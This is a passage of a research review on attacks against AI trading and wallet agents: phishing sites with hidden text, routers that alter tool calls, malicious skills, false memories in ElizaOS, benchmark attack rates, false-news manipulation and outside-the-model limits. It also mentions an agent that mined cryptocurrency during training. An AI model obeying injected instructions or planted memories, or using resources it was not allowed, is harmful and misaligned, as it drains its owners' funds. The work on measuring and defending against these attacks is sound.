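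The website in the second campaign imitated DeBank, a popular service for tracking DeFi holdings, and did not ask for a payment. It used hidden text to persuade AI models that it was the official site. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given it alongside other websites, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given it alone. This fits Wang and Saxena's argument that a filter needs something outside the text to compare it with. An agent could always make that comparison if it kept a list of genuine addresses for the services it uses.

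Both campaigns could run without further human effort, since the same web page can deceive many agents. SC Media adds that the payment code contains the long explanatory comments typical of AI-written programs, so the attacker may also have used a model to build the site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) and the other reports of Zscaler's work identify no agent that paid, but if one did, the case would come close to automated predation.

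### Routers between the agent and its model

Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that forwards requests to one of several model providers. Developers use routers because they can be cheaper or more convenient than a separate account with each provider. The router can read everything that passes through it, including any passwords or keys. It can also alter the model's reply before it reaches the agent's software, including any request to use a tool, such as a program that runs commands or makes payments. No provider offers a way to verify that a tool request is the one the model produced.

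Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of them, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. The researchers also sent bait credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the routers, and 17 routers used them. One router also took ether from a wallet whose private key the researchers had planted.

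Nine of the 428 routers, or about 2%, injected malicious tool calls, although news reports often say 26 did. That figure seems to include the 17 routers that used the bait credentials, and it is the correct total of misbehaving routers only if no router did both. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* gives 28, apparently by also adding two routers that used tricks to avoid detection, although these were probably already among the nine.

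Some of the malicious routers attacked only under certain conditions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one began altering replies only after 50 normal requests, and another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking its user. A developer who tested either router briefly, approving each step by hand, would have seen nothing wrong.

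Many agent sessions run without approval. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected routers as decoys, and strangers began sending traffic through them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials and included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, of which 401 (91%) ran autonomously. This shows that users hand over control to agents and send credentials through services they know little about. However, these users were writing software, so the results don't show how trading agents operate.

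The confirmed theft of cryptocurrency was from the researchers' own decoy. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) calls it "real cryptocurrency theft", and real ether did move, but no user of a trading agent lost it. Spark describes a router that drained $500,000 from a single wallet, but names neither the victim nor a source. The only theft that Liu and colleagues list among their main results is the one from the planted key. The $500,000 loss may have happened, but the published evidence is too weak to count it.

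A router can automatically exploit an agent by altering a tool request, because the agent carries out any request that appears to come from its model. This would be predation if the router's operator profited from it. A router that steals a private key is committing ordinary theft. Keeping keys in separate hardware prevents that theft but doesn't stop the router from altering tool requests.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install themselves. One blocks any action the user's rules don't explicitly allow, another looks for unusual replies, and the third keeps a tamper-resistant log. Help Net Security points out that none of them can prove that a reply is the one the model wrote. Connecting directly to the model provider avoids the router, but the agent's other software can still be compromised.

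### Malicious add-ons

Owners can extend some agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites the security firm Koi Research, which counted 341 malicious skills for the software now called OpenClaw. Lobstar Wilde also used this software. According to the title of Koi's report, the bot that the skills targeted found them itself.

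The count covers malicious packages, not victims. Owners may never have installed some of these skills, and others may never have reached a wallet after being installed. The count shows that attackers put considerable effort into this route, but it can't be used to calculate losses.

A malicious skill can also contain ordinary malware that copies private keys from the owner's computer, but a skill exploits the agent itself only if its instructions mislead the model.

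### Tracing the $45 million claim

By far the largest loss attributed to attacks on AI trading agents is $40–45 million in early 2026. Writers who repeat the claim disagree about what happened.

Noda's *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever*, a post on BlockEden.xyz's blog, gives one version, in which attackers distorted the prices of thinly traded tokens, knowing how several AI agents would react. The first agent's trades set off more trades, and within minutes the attackers had taken more than $45 million. If this were true, it would be the clearest known case of predation on trading agents, and about six times as large as the theft from jaredfromsubway.eth.

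Noda doesn't name an agent, a victim or a transaction. He writes that the exploit happened in early 2026 and was dominating headlines in April. The post's opening sentence describes an AI agent as the thief, but the rest describes agents as the victims. A theft of this size from public pools would leave transactions that security companies could examine, as they did within days for much smaller losses. The post ends with an advertisement for BlockEden.xyz's services.

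Spark gives another version, in which attackers planted malicious instructions in the stored memory of trading agents on Solana. It names Step Finance, a company that helped people manage their Solana holdings, and dates the attack to January 2026. Noda also mentions Step Finance, but as a separate $40 million loss, so the two accounts can't both be right about where the $45 million came from.

Thieves took about $40 million from Step Finance's treasury on 31 January, according to a company statement of 2 February quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). The company attributed the theft to "our executive team's devices being compromised", an explanation that involves no AI agents. It had recovered about $4.7 million.

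Outside accounts agree with the company on the cause. *Explained*, by the security firm Halborn, treats the theft as an attack on private keys and the systems that sign transactions. Rekt's *Step Finance* cites a CertiK alert that someone transferred control of 261,854 SOL to a new wallet and then withdrew it. The transfer required the owner's authority, which a thief could have obtained through an executive's device. Rekt concludes that someone tricked an executive into giving up access, but this is a guess because Step Finance did not explain how the thieves got into the devices.

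Estimates of the loss also differ. Rekt puts it at $27.3 million, which seems to cover only the SOL, and Halborn puts it at about $30 million. The company's figure of $40 million covers the whole treasury.

The stories about AI agents clearly describe the same theft. Spark and Noda both refer to unauthorised transfers of more than 261,000 SOL, and Spark gives the same $4.7 million recovery. Spark lists SolanaFloor and Remora Markets as other platforms the attack affected, but Step Finance ran both. Invezz's *Solana DeFi platform Step Finance shuts down after hack* (2026) reports that the company closed all three businesses in February after failing to find new funding or a buyer.

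Spark also claims that 45.6% of the affected teams relied on shared API keys, which are passwords that programs use to connect to a service. That percentage is impossible for the three platforms Spark names, because one of three would be 33% and two would be 67%. It probably comes from a survey of a larger group.

Researchers have planted false memories in agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for crypto agents, so the method that Spark describes is possible. But neither Spark nor Noda offers evidence that anyone used it, or any other attack on an AI agent, against Step Finance. The company's account is the best available, because the company had access to the devices and wallets. The company also had little reason to conceal an attack on its agents by admitting instead that its executives had let thieves in.

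How $40 million became $45 million is unclear. Somebody may have added the $4.7 million that Step Finance recovered instead of subtracting it. Noda also lists a $5 million loss at Makina Finance, another DeFi project, which would bring the total to $45 million. That loss came from a series of loans and price manipulations, and the description doesn't show that an AI agent was among the victims. Another $45 million figure, reported in The Shib Daily's *$45M Stolen From Coinbase Users in Weeklong Scam Wave* (2025), refers to scams against Coinbase's human customers in May 2025.

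Later articles have combined these elements. *AI Agents Expose Crypto Wallet Security Gap* (Wang, 2026), a post on a site for programmers, attributes more than $45 million in losses to weaknesses in AI agents. It gives Step Finance as the main example and correctly mentions the executives' devices. None of these articles identifies a new victim or transaction, so their repetition of the figure does not confirm it.

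Spark's table of losses from AI agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only one of its five entries, the theft from Grok's wallet, is a well-documented loss through manipulation of an agent. The others are the misdescribed Step Finance theft, the untraced $500,000, an undisclosed loss among more than 90 organisations whose AI tools attackers had exploited, and an experimental Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers during training.

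### The cases by cause

The losses at Freysa, AIXBT, Grok's wallet and Lobstar Wilde total about $800,000 at their highest reported values, less than 2% of the $45 million claim. More than half of that $800,000 is the paper value of Lobstar Wilde's tokens. None of the four is confirmed to have been exploited by an automated actor. The hostile websites and the routers that altered replies are the closest examples of such exploitation, but nobody has identified a trading agent that lost money to either.

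This is only weak evidence that such predation is rare. Almost none of the attacks on MEV bots that Yang and colleagues found were already public, and nobody has published a similar search for attacks on LLM agents. The cases that reach the news also tend to involve large sums or a public conversation on X. An owner whose agent paid $3 for a worthless key, or bought a bad token after reading its description, might never notice the attack.

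| Cause | Case | Reported loss | Attacker | Predation by an automated actor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in a public game | Freysa, November 2024 | $47,316, mostly from players' fees | Human player | No |
| Break-in to the control dashboard | AIXBT, March 2025 | 55.5 ETH (about $106,200) | Unknown intruder | No evidence of it |
| One AI system's output accepted as a command by another | Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | $150,000–200,000, of which 80% came back | Apparently a person | No |
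| Agent's own error | Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | $441,000 on paper, about $40,000 when sold | None | No |
| Compromised executives' devices | Step Finance, January 2026 | About $40 million, of which $4.7 million came back | Unknown thieves | No, and no known AI agent involved |
| Hidden instructions on websites | Zscaler's first campaign, July 2026 | None confirmed | Unknown, using automated websites | Attempted |
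| Altered replies and stolen credentials | Router study, April 2026 | Ether from one decoy wallet | Router operators, partly automated | Possible, but no agent's loss confirmed |
| Malicious add-ons | Koi's count of 341 skills, 2026 | No figure | Skills' publishers | Not established |

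## Experiments with injected instructions and false memories

Public incidents rarely show exactly why an agent made a payment. In an experiment, researchers can run the same attack hundreds of times against the same agent, with and without a defence, and count how often the attack succeeds.

### A false record in ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that post on social media and trade cryptocurrency. Its language model chooses which plugins to run, and the plugins carry out the actions, including signing transactions. The plugins hold the keys, but the model can still call the transfer plugin when it shouldn't.

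In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (first posted as *AI Agents in Cryptoland*), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and to a wallet on an Ethereum test network. When a reply to one of its posts asked for 0.001 ETH, the agent sent it. They repeated the test on the main Ethereum network, and the agent sent real ether.

The researchers stopped this attack by putting outside text between tags and telling the model to treat everything inside them as data. But this defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The agent could see the record of that transfer, which made the stranger's request look normal.

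ElizaOS keeps an agent's conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database and retrieves parts of them later. Patlan and colleagues exploited this by sending an agent a message on Discord, a chat service, that contained a made-up exchange about transfers followed by a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user later asked it on X to transfer some test ether, the agent retrieved the made-up exchange along with its real history and sent the ether to the attacker's address.

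The attacker only needed to be able to message the agent, and the victim could not see the message. The researchers also wrote a false record directly into another agent's database, and that agent redirected a transfer on a test network for Cosmos, a different blockchain. A stranger would not normally have such access, but many ElizaOS bots store their memory with online providers that an attacker might break into.

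### A benchmark for crypto agents

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible. To measure how often they work, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks with 564 attack cases. In one task, the agent has to check the price of ether and place an order that fits the recent trend, while the attacker tries to make it buy a different token. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

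The researchers put the same core text either in data the agent fetched (prompt injection) or in its stored history (memory injection). They wrapped the prompt injections in a persuasive message that used the names of the user and the model, but gave the memory injections only a neutral introduction.

The experiments tested four models under three sets of standing instructions. All three sets labelled outside text and memories as data. One added a security warning, and another told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. The table gives attack success rates for the trading tasks.

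| Model | Prompt injection: labels only | With warning | With confirmation | Memory injection: labels only | With warning | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 55% | 11% | 95% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 22% | 4% | 96% | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 12% | 11% | 79% | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 74% | 57% | 36% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four models tested, acted on most of the false memories unless it had to ask for confirmation. Across all tasks and instructions, memory injection succeeded against it 55% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for prompt injection.

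The confirmation rule protected the other models mainly by stopping them from completing tasks. GPT-4o completed 68 of the 78 ordinary trading tasks with labels only, but just 11 when it had to ask for confirmation first, presumably because the simulation had no user to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still completed 61, so the rule gave it some protection without stopping most of its work. In some of the benchmark's false memories, the user had already approved the action, which may explain why the rule wasn't more effective.

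Every memory trial began with the false record already in the agent's history and in the model's context. A real attacker would first have to get the record stored, and the agent would then have to retrieve it at the right moment. An outside attacker's chance of success is therefore lower than these rates.

Further training worked much better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues retrained a small open model, Qwen 2.5, on 3,000 ordinary requests and about 2,200 crypto requests paired with false memories. Memory injection then succeeded on 1.7% of one-step tasks, down from 85.1%, and the model still completed 87% of ordinary tasks. But the researchers designed both the training examples and the test attacks, so the model might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of false memory.

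### Why false memories are harder to stop

A prompt injection can usually affect the agent only while the text is in the model's context. If the agent ignores a hostile post, the attacker has to get it to read another one. A false memory returns to the context whenever the agent retrieves it, even after the attacker has deleted the original message, so it can affect a valuable transaction later.

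False memories also get past defences that stop the same text elsewhere. The benchmark labelled memories as data, and the security warning mentioned risky information in memory. These measures helped only somewhat because an agent consults its memory partly to learn what its owner wants. A note that the owner prefers one token to another is data, but it also works as an instruction, and ignoring all such notes would defeat much of the purpose of having a memory.

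The better remedy is to control what enters the memory. Mao and colleagues recommend recording the source and time of every entry, limiting which channels can write to long-term memory, and letting old entries expire. They also suggest comparing stored experiences with the blockchain, which would expose a false record of a past trade but not a false claim about the owner's wishes. In ElizaOS, keeping each user's history separate would have stopped the Discord message from affecting another user's transfer.

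### How newer models score

Nobody appears to have published CrAIBench results for newer models. Other tests suggest that the best recent models resist simple prompt injections well. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested the type of persuasive message that Patlan and colleagues had used. These messages succeeded 5% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written for the task raised these rates to only 5.6% and 3%.

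A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which people made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the competition's 37 harmful behaviours. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, covering all 37 behaviours.

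Newer models aren't always safer, and attack success rates depend heavily on the test. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-5, 13% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8% against the small GPT-5-Nano. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports success rates of 58% against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, on attacks that include tampering with legal documents. None of these tests involved trading. In Wang and Saxena's experiment with a stock-trading agent, attacks that used instructions succeeded 14% of the time.

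In *Proof-Gated Signing*, the most recent test on crypto wallets and a very small one, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model ten wallet tasks each, six of which contained an attack. Both models fell for a fake bridge in the documentation they were reading. It looked the same as a genuine bridge, so there was no obviously suspicious instruction to reject. Opus fell for none of the other attacks. Haiku, by its own account, also tried to follow two other malicious requests, which a safety filter blocked. Each model met each attack only once, and the agents knew they were in a research test, which may have made them more careful.

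Results for false memories vary with the model and the attacker's goal. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested whether planted memories could make coding agents favour a particular brand, which resembles making a trading agent favour a particular token. The attack worked in all ten trials with GPT-5.5, four of ten with GPT-5.2, and none with Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 was more resistant than GPT-5.2 to planted memories meant to make the agent leak passwords, so a newer model can become more vulnerable to one goal even as it improves against another.

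A model may also store a malicious memory without acting on it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) screened 21 models. Three OpenAI models saved the planted memory every time, but none of the 21 carried out the attack. The screen was small and the user directly told the models to save the memory, so it is weak evidence about attacks by strangers. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests this more realistically by removing the source of the attack and starting a new session before checking whether the agent acts on what it stored. A similar test with crypto transfers and current models would show whether the ElizaOS results still hold.

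### Editing the agent's own prompts

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how attacks affect trading results. Their agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large American stocks using one month of historical prices. In the "adaptive" agent, the model chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

In the prompt injection test, the researchers rewrote the agents' standing instructions to reverse signals about which way prices would move. The adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost all its money in one stock. Its return for the month fell from 7.8% to 0.9%, and would have fallen further if the simulation had included trading costs. The procedural agent kept trading at about its normal rate, and its return fell from 0.9% to 0.6%.

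The attacker in this test can edit the agent's prompts, which is far more access than an outsider has. Someone who writes a social media post or a token description can only add to the text that the agent reads. The intruder who broke into AIXBT's dashboard had access closer to what Yan and colleagues assume, and used it to order a transfer. An attacker who can order a transfer has little reason to make the agent trade badly. The test shows how much damage a corrupted prompt can do, but not how likely an outsider is to corrupt one.

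The same is true of the tests in which the researchers changed the agents' records. When they added false trades to the file that listed an agent's holdings, the adaptive agent's return fell from 7.8% to 1.9%. In another test, they altered the positions shown to the agents. The adaptive agent always saw that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. The procedural agent always saw a holding that it was supposed to reduce, so it kept selling shares it didn't have and lost about 61% of its money when the market rose.

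The adaptive agent's return increased to 9.8% in that test because the stock it kept buying went up. One month of returns is therefore a poor measure of how badly an attack has distorted an agent's decisions. Yan and colleagues also report only one result for each condition, which doesn't show how much the returns would vary by chance. No attacker traded against the agents, so the losses don't show how much an attacker could earn.

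An owner can prevent this kind of failure with ordinary code that compares the agent's records with the broker's or the blockchain's before each trade. The simulation kept a correct log of every position, but the agents never checked it.

### Token metadata

Mao and colleagues write that an attacker could hide instructions in token names, contract descriptions and notes attached to transactions. Alqithami also lists token metadata, which a token's creator writes freely, as a channel for such attacks. Both surveys rely on examples and give no success rates.

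No published experiment appears to have measured how often instructions in token metadata work. Ghosh mentioned the danger but placed the injected instructions elsewhere, such as in an invoice and in the output of a pricing tool. No documented loss has begun with a token's name or description.

The argument is reasonable. Issuing a token is a cheap way to reach many agents, and experiments with web pages, emails and social media posts have shown that models sometimes obey instructions in material they fetch. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) also found that misleading names and descriptions can make agents choose a malicious software tool, although choosing a tool is different from buying a token.

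Evidence is missing on how trading agents handle token descriptions. Some may give the model only a price and a contract address, and others may shorten or filter the description. An agent that trades only large, established tokens would rarely see text written by a stranger. Researchers could measure the risk on a test network by giving the same agents tokens that differ only in whether the description contains an instruction. A third version could instead contain a false claim, such as that a well-known company backs the token.

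### Limits outside the model

Since instructions to the model often fail, the main alternative is to set limits in software that the model can't change. This software checks the transaction rather than the text that led to it, so a persuasive message doesn't affect the result. A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose. A list of approved addresses would have blocked the redirected ElizaOS transfer and the payment from Grok's wallet. Simulating a transaction before signing it shows which tokens would enter and leave the wallet. Approving only the exact amount needed for a trade leaves no spending permission open afterward.

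Patlan and colleagues also suggest a list of approved addresses and confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. They point out that a fixed list is awkward for users who often pay new addresses, and that frequent confirmations defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

Ghosh compared several such checks on a simulated blockchain, using 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones.

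| Check | Harmful scenarios stopped | Harmless scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation with limits on losses and approvals | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| The same, plus conditions that the wallet enforces | 93.6% | 97.5% |

The simulation's main weakness is that conditions can change between the check and the trade. It missed all 50 scenarios in which this happened. In these scenarios, a token's owner raised its transfer fee, a pool's owner replaced its code, or a bot made a sandwich attack.

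The strongest check solves this with a wallet that is itself a smart contract, which carries out the trade and checks the result in the same transaction. If the wallet has received too little or an approval is larger than expected, it cancels the whole transaction. This works like a slippage tolerance for the whole wallet, but separate software sets the limits, so a deceived agent can't loosen them. The system also refuses any transaction that would leave an untrusted contract with an open approval, the weakness that cost jaredfromsubway.eth about $7.5 million. The system adds roughly 0.1–0.2 seconds per check and about 41,000 units of gas, or around $1 at typical prices in the paper's examples.

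Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review transactions in about half of the scenarios. It stopped 58% of the attacks, including every large swap that had no minimum payout, but it approved all the deposits to fake bridges. Showing it the simulation's results made it approve more trades in pools whose owner was going to replace the code after the check. It approved two of five such trades without the results and all five with them, apparently because the results were clean.

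Ghosh designed the attacks alongside the defence, so real attackers might do better or worse than these percentages. The results are more useful for showing which check stops which kind of attack.

### Harmful trades within the limits

Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, tested a similar layer for agents that trade on an exchange. Three of the five authors work for True Trading, a trading firm. The layer receives each order from the agent and can allow, reduce or block it. It caps position sizes, borrowing, the number of orders and slippage, and accepts only approved tools and markets. The limits tighten when prices are volatile or when the agent is using an add-on from an untrusted source.

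The researchers replayed three months of prices for bitcoin and ether futures on Binance, a large crypto exchange. Futures let traders bet on a price with borrowed money, so bad orders can lose a lot of money. Alongside the agent's normal orders, a script submitted harmful ones, such as oversized positions and rapid switches between buying and selling. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already deceived the language model, and did not try to deceive one themselves.

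With no controls, every attack got through, and the account fell as much as 46% from its peak. Ordinary fixed limits let 88% of the attacks through and reduced the largest fall to 12%. The full system let 73% through, kept the largest fall to about 3%, and blocked no legitimate orders.

The layer thus let most attacks through but made them much less costly. Borjigin and colleagues say it usually caught orders that clearly broke a limit or used an unauthorised tool. Most successful attacks either came when the market was close to the line between calm and volatile, or stayed within the formal limits but were harmful in the circumstances. This explanation doesn't quite fit the paper's definition of success, which requires an order to break a rule, so the 73% figure is hard to interpret.

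The figure also depends on the researchers' choice of settings. They searched for settings that let through no more than 80% of attacks and blocked no more than 20% of legitimate orders. Stricter settings would have stopped more attacks but might have blocked more legitimate orders. The smaller losses may also be due in large part to smaller positions, since the agent lost money on average with and without the layer. A run without attacks would have separated the effect of smaller positions from the effect of stopping attacks, but the published results don't include one.

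Ghosh tested the same weakness with an attacker who knew the wallet's rules. The wallet allowed a trade to lose up to about 3% of its value, to cover normal costs. The attacker's pool took about 1.8% on each of 20 to 30 swaps, so no single trade looked wrong. In nine of ten cases, the swaps continued until the wallet reached its limit of $5,000 in losses per session. By then the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. Without the limit, the attacker took up to $10,800. The limit would reset in a new session.

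A lower limit would reduce the attacker's profit but would also block more harmless transactions, because the wallet can't distinguish an attacker's cut from ordinary fees and price impact. In one test, the $5,000 limit blocked nine of 200 harmless transactions.

A single bad purchase can also pass every check. Suppose a false description persuades an agent to spend $500 on a worthless token. The amount is under the cap, the exchange is on the approved list, the approval is for the exact amount, and the simulation correctly predicts that the token will arrive. Ghosh's system would refuse the trade because it rejects any token without a trusted price, but that rule would also stop an agent from trading most new tokens. A false report about a large company is even harder to guard against this way, because the agent responds with an ordinary order for a stock it is allowed to trade.

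## Experiments with false news and market data

In experiments by Wang and Saxena, an attacker who could only post in public changed most of a simple trading agent's decisions. The attacker didn't know the agent's model or instructions, had no money to trade with and couldn't take over a real news outlet. The agent was their own short GPT-4o-mini program, which buys, sells or holds one stock.

The researchers wrote 62 short texts, 25 to compare techniques and 37 to imitate events that move share prices, such as takeovers and regulators' decisions. They recorded the agent's decision on each of 15 US stocks with ordinary news, then added one false item. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. The experiments covered about 10,000 decisions. When the researchers repeated 150 decisions without a false item, none changed, so chance doesn't explain the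 results.

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| **False information, all kinds** | **62%** |
| A specific false fact | 79% |
| Made-up technical indicators | 65% |
| One claim that seems to come from several sources | 62% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claim about investors' mood | 51% |
| **Injected instructions, all kinds** | **14%** |
| Claim to have authority over the agent | 23% |
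| Direct order | 17% |
| Attempt to get around the agent's rules | 9% |
| Attempt to misuse the agent's tools | 7% |

The agent had no tools, so the last kind of instruction could not work as intended. Excluding that kind, instructions succeeded 16% of the time, and false information was 3.8 times as effective as instructions, rather than 4.5 times. About 95% of all successes changed the action, such as from hold to sell, and the rest changed only the number of shares.

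Many of the 10,000 decisions are near-repeats, because the main comparison covers only 15 stocks on a single trading day, with ten runs for each text and stock. That is enough to show a large gap between the two kinds of attack on that day, but the exact percentages could be quite different in another market.

### What the agent checked and what it ignored

Two of the false facts, one about an executive's arrest and one about a resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. The arrest report stopped working completely when Wang and Saxena removed either its named source or its urgent wording, even though the claim stayed the same. Describing reports as unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%. The agent thus seemed to judge the news by how credible it sounded. A filter can't just remove those signs of credibility, because real breaking news has them too.

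This finding is less general than it looks, because the researchers tested each report on only one stock, with five runs per wording. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, is evidence against it. Three newer models usually sold a stock after reading an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company. Wang and Saxena also cite Lu and Zhang's *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), in which planted articles influenced AI forecasters equally, whichever publisher the articles were attributed to.

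The agent's own plans affected its response to false information more than the attacker's technique did. False information changed 68% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent had not intended to trade, compared with 48% on the five it had intended to buy. Made-up indicators worked 91% of the time on the stocks it had not intended to trade, but only 12% of the time on those it had intended to buy, where its real indicators already supported a purchase. Specific false facts, however, stopped or reversed every planned purchase.

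No attack changed the decision when the agent already owned the stock. The researchers don't treat this as resistance, because the agent was about to sell anyway, so the test could not detect an effect from bad news. False good news scored higher than false bad news, but this comparison has the same problem, because an agent that owns nothing often can't respond to bad news in a way the test would count.

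Owners can reduce the risk with a more cautious trading policy. In a test on five stocks, attacks succeeded 28% of the time under the agent's conservative setting, compared with 55% under the medium setting. The conservative setting blocked every attack on stocks the agent had planned to leave alone, but did not protect planned purchases.

The agent did check which company a report was about. False news about one company changed its decision on another only 7% of the time, mostly between firms in related businesses. But adding up to 240 headlines of general market commentary to the feed didn't weaken the strongest attacks. The researchers did not test whether the agent would still act on a false report if other articles contradicted it.

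### Larger models and realistic feeds

Larger models resisted some of the techniques. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o, and 45% against GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-4o ignored made-up indicators and false agreement between sources, apparently because it could compare them with the real data in its prompt. It acted on 93% of false facts because it had no data to check them against. GPT-5 acted on only 43% of the false facts but on 60% of the made-up indicators. Each percentage comes from 15 or 30 runs, so small differences between the models mean little.

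In the main test, Wang and Saxena put the false item last in the feed and labeled it as adversarial. They then tested 12 of their strongest items as ordinary headlines at the top.

| Model | Labelled as adversarial | Presented as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but acted on almost half of the unlabelled ones. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a vulnerable model look immune. The researchers changed the item's label and position at the same time, so the new position may explain some of the difference.

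This test used only false news. Injected instructions might also work better without a label, so the gap between 62% and 14% may not hold in a real feed. The researchers used mostly fast, cheap models, so it is unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Why wallet assistants obey more readily

Injected instructions had a low success rate, while in the ElizaOS experiments an agent sent ether to a stranger who simply asked for it. The two kinds of agent have different jobs. A wallet assistant is built to carry out requests and has a tool for transfers, and a stranger's request can look much like the owner's.

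The trader in Wang and Saxena's test can reply only with an action, an amount and two prices, so no text can make it send money to an attacker. An injected instruction can at most change the trade, and only by overriding the trader's standing rules about when to trade. False news can change the trade while the trader still follows those rules.

However, a narrow task doesn't make an agent ignore instructions. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of agents that was also limited to buying, selling or holding. The team ran mainly on GPT-4.1 and traded bitcoin and four large technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. An attack counted as a success only if the team made the trade the attacker wanted on a day when it would otherwise have done something else.

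The attacks succeeded about 20% of the time when a tenth of the team's news articles were false, and 24–30% of the time when a tenth of its social media posts contained added instructions. The difference was not statistically significant, so false news had no advantage here. The instructions pushed the team towards a trade it was allowed to make, which may explain why they worked about as well as false news.

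The actions an agent can take are therefore a better guide to the risk than the type of attack. An attacker's instructions are most dangerous to an agent that can pay anyone.

### Small changes to real news and data

Some attacks alter genuine news instead of inventing stories. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov changed one day's headlines by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and adding text that people can't see. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70 points, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

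The trading system in that study combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether each headline was good or bad news. The model only scored headlines, so the result may not carry over to an agent that reasons about the news and chooses the trade. This kind of attack is easier to stop than an ordinary false sentence, because software can check for strange characters and hidden text before the model reads the headline.

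Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, used a language model to make small changes to real bitcoin news, such as altering a number or a stated cause. Their system learned from the trading agent's reactions which kinds of change worked, and it changed 16 of the agent's 60 daily decisions. The system could also alter the agent's standing instructions, which an outsider would not be able to do. Without that ability, it changed 14 decisions.

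The study also tested a defence in which the agent received a summary of recent prices and of what had happened after similar periods in the past. This reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11, but past prices can't show whether a surprising event has really happened.

In this experiment, 69% of the items that the agent retrieved were fake. That is a much higher share than most agents would see, yet almost three-quarters of the decisions stayed the same. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* misreports the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision.

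Even accurate data can mislead a model. In Lee and Park's *Market Signal Injection* (2026), a rival changed the format of the numbers, the order of competitors or the accompanying commentary, but not the values. The AI pricing agents chose different prices as a result. A check that only compares the numbers with a trusted source would not have detected these changes.

### Debate and hierarchy in teams of agents

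Many published trading systems divide the work among several language models, with roles such as news analyst, risk manager and trader. If one model accepts a false report, the others might catch the error or repeat it. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks, using one attack for each of their five techniques.

In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its price chart and news sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the debate, three analysts form their own views, then discuss them for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

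| Design | Changed from the single agent's normal decision | Changed from the team's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The false story appeared in at least one report from an analyst or other intermediate agent in every run, even in the star. The star's trader did not act on the story because the aggregator had compared it with the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, then passed on a cautious summary instead of an alarming headline. In the debate, the analysts read each other's arguments and began to repeat the story, so the trader received what looked like three independent analyses that agreed.

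This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, because the debate had no aggregator and its trader read the full discussion, including the original story. Repeating the debate with an aggregator to summarise it would show whether the discussion itself caused the failure.

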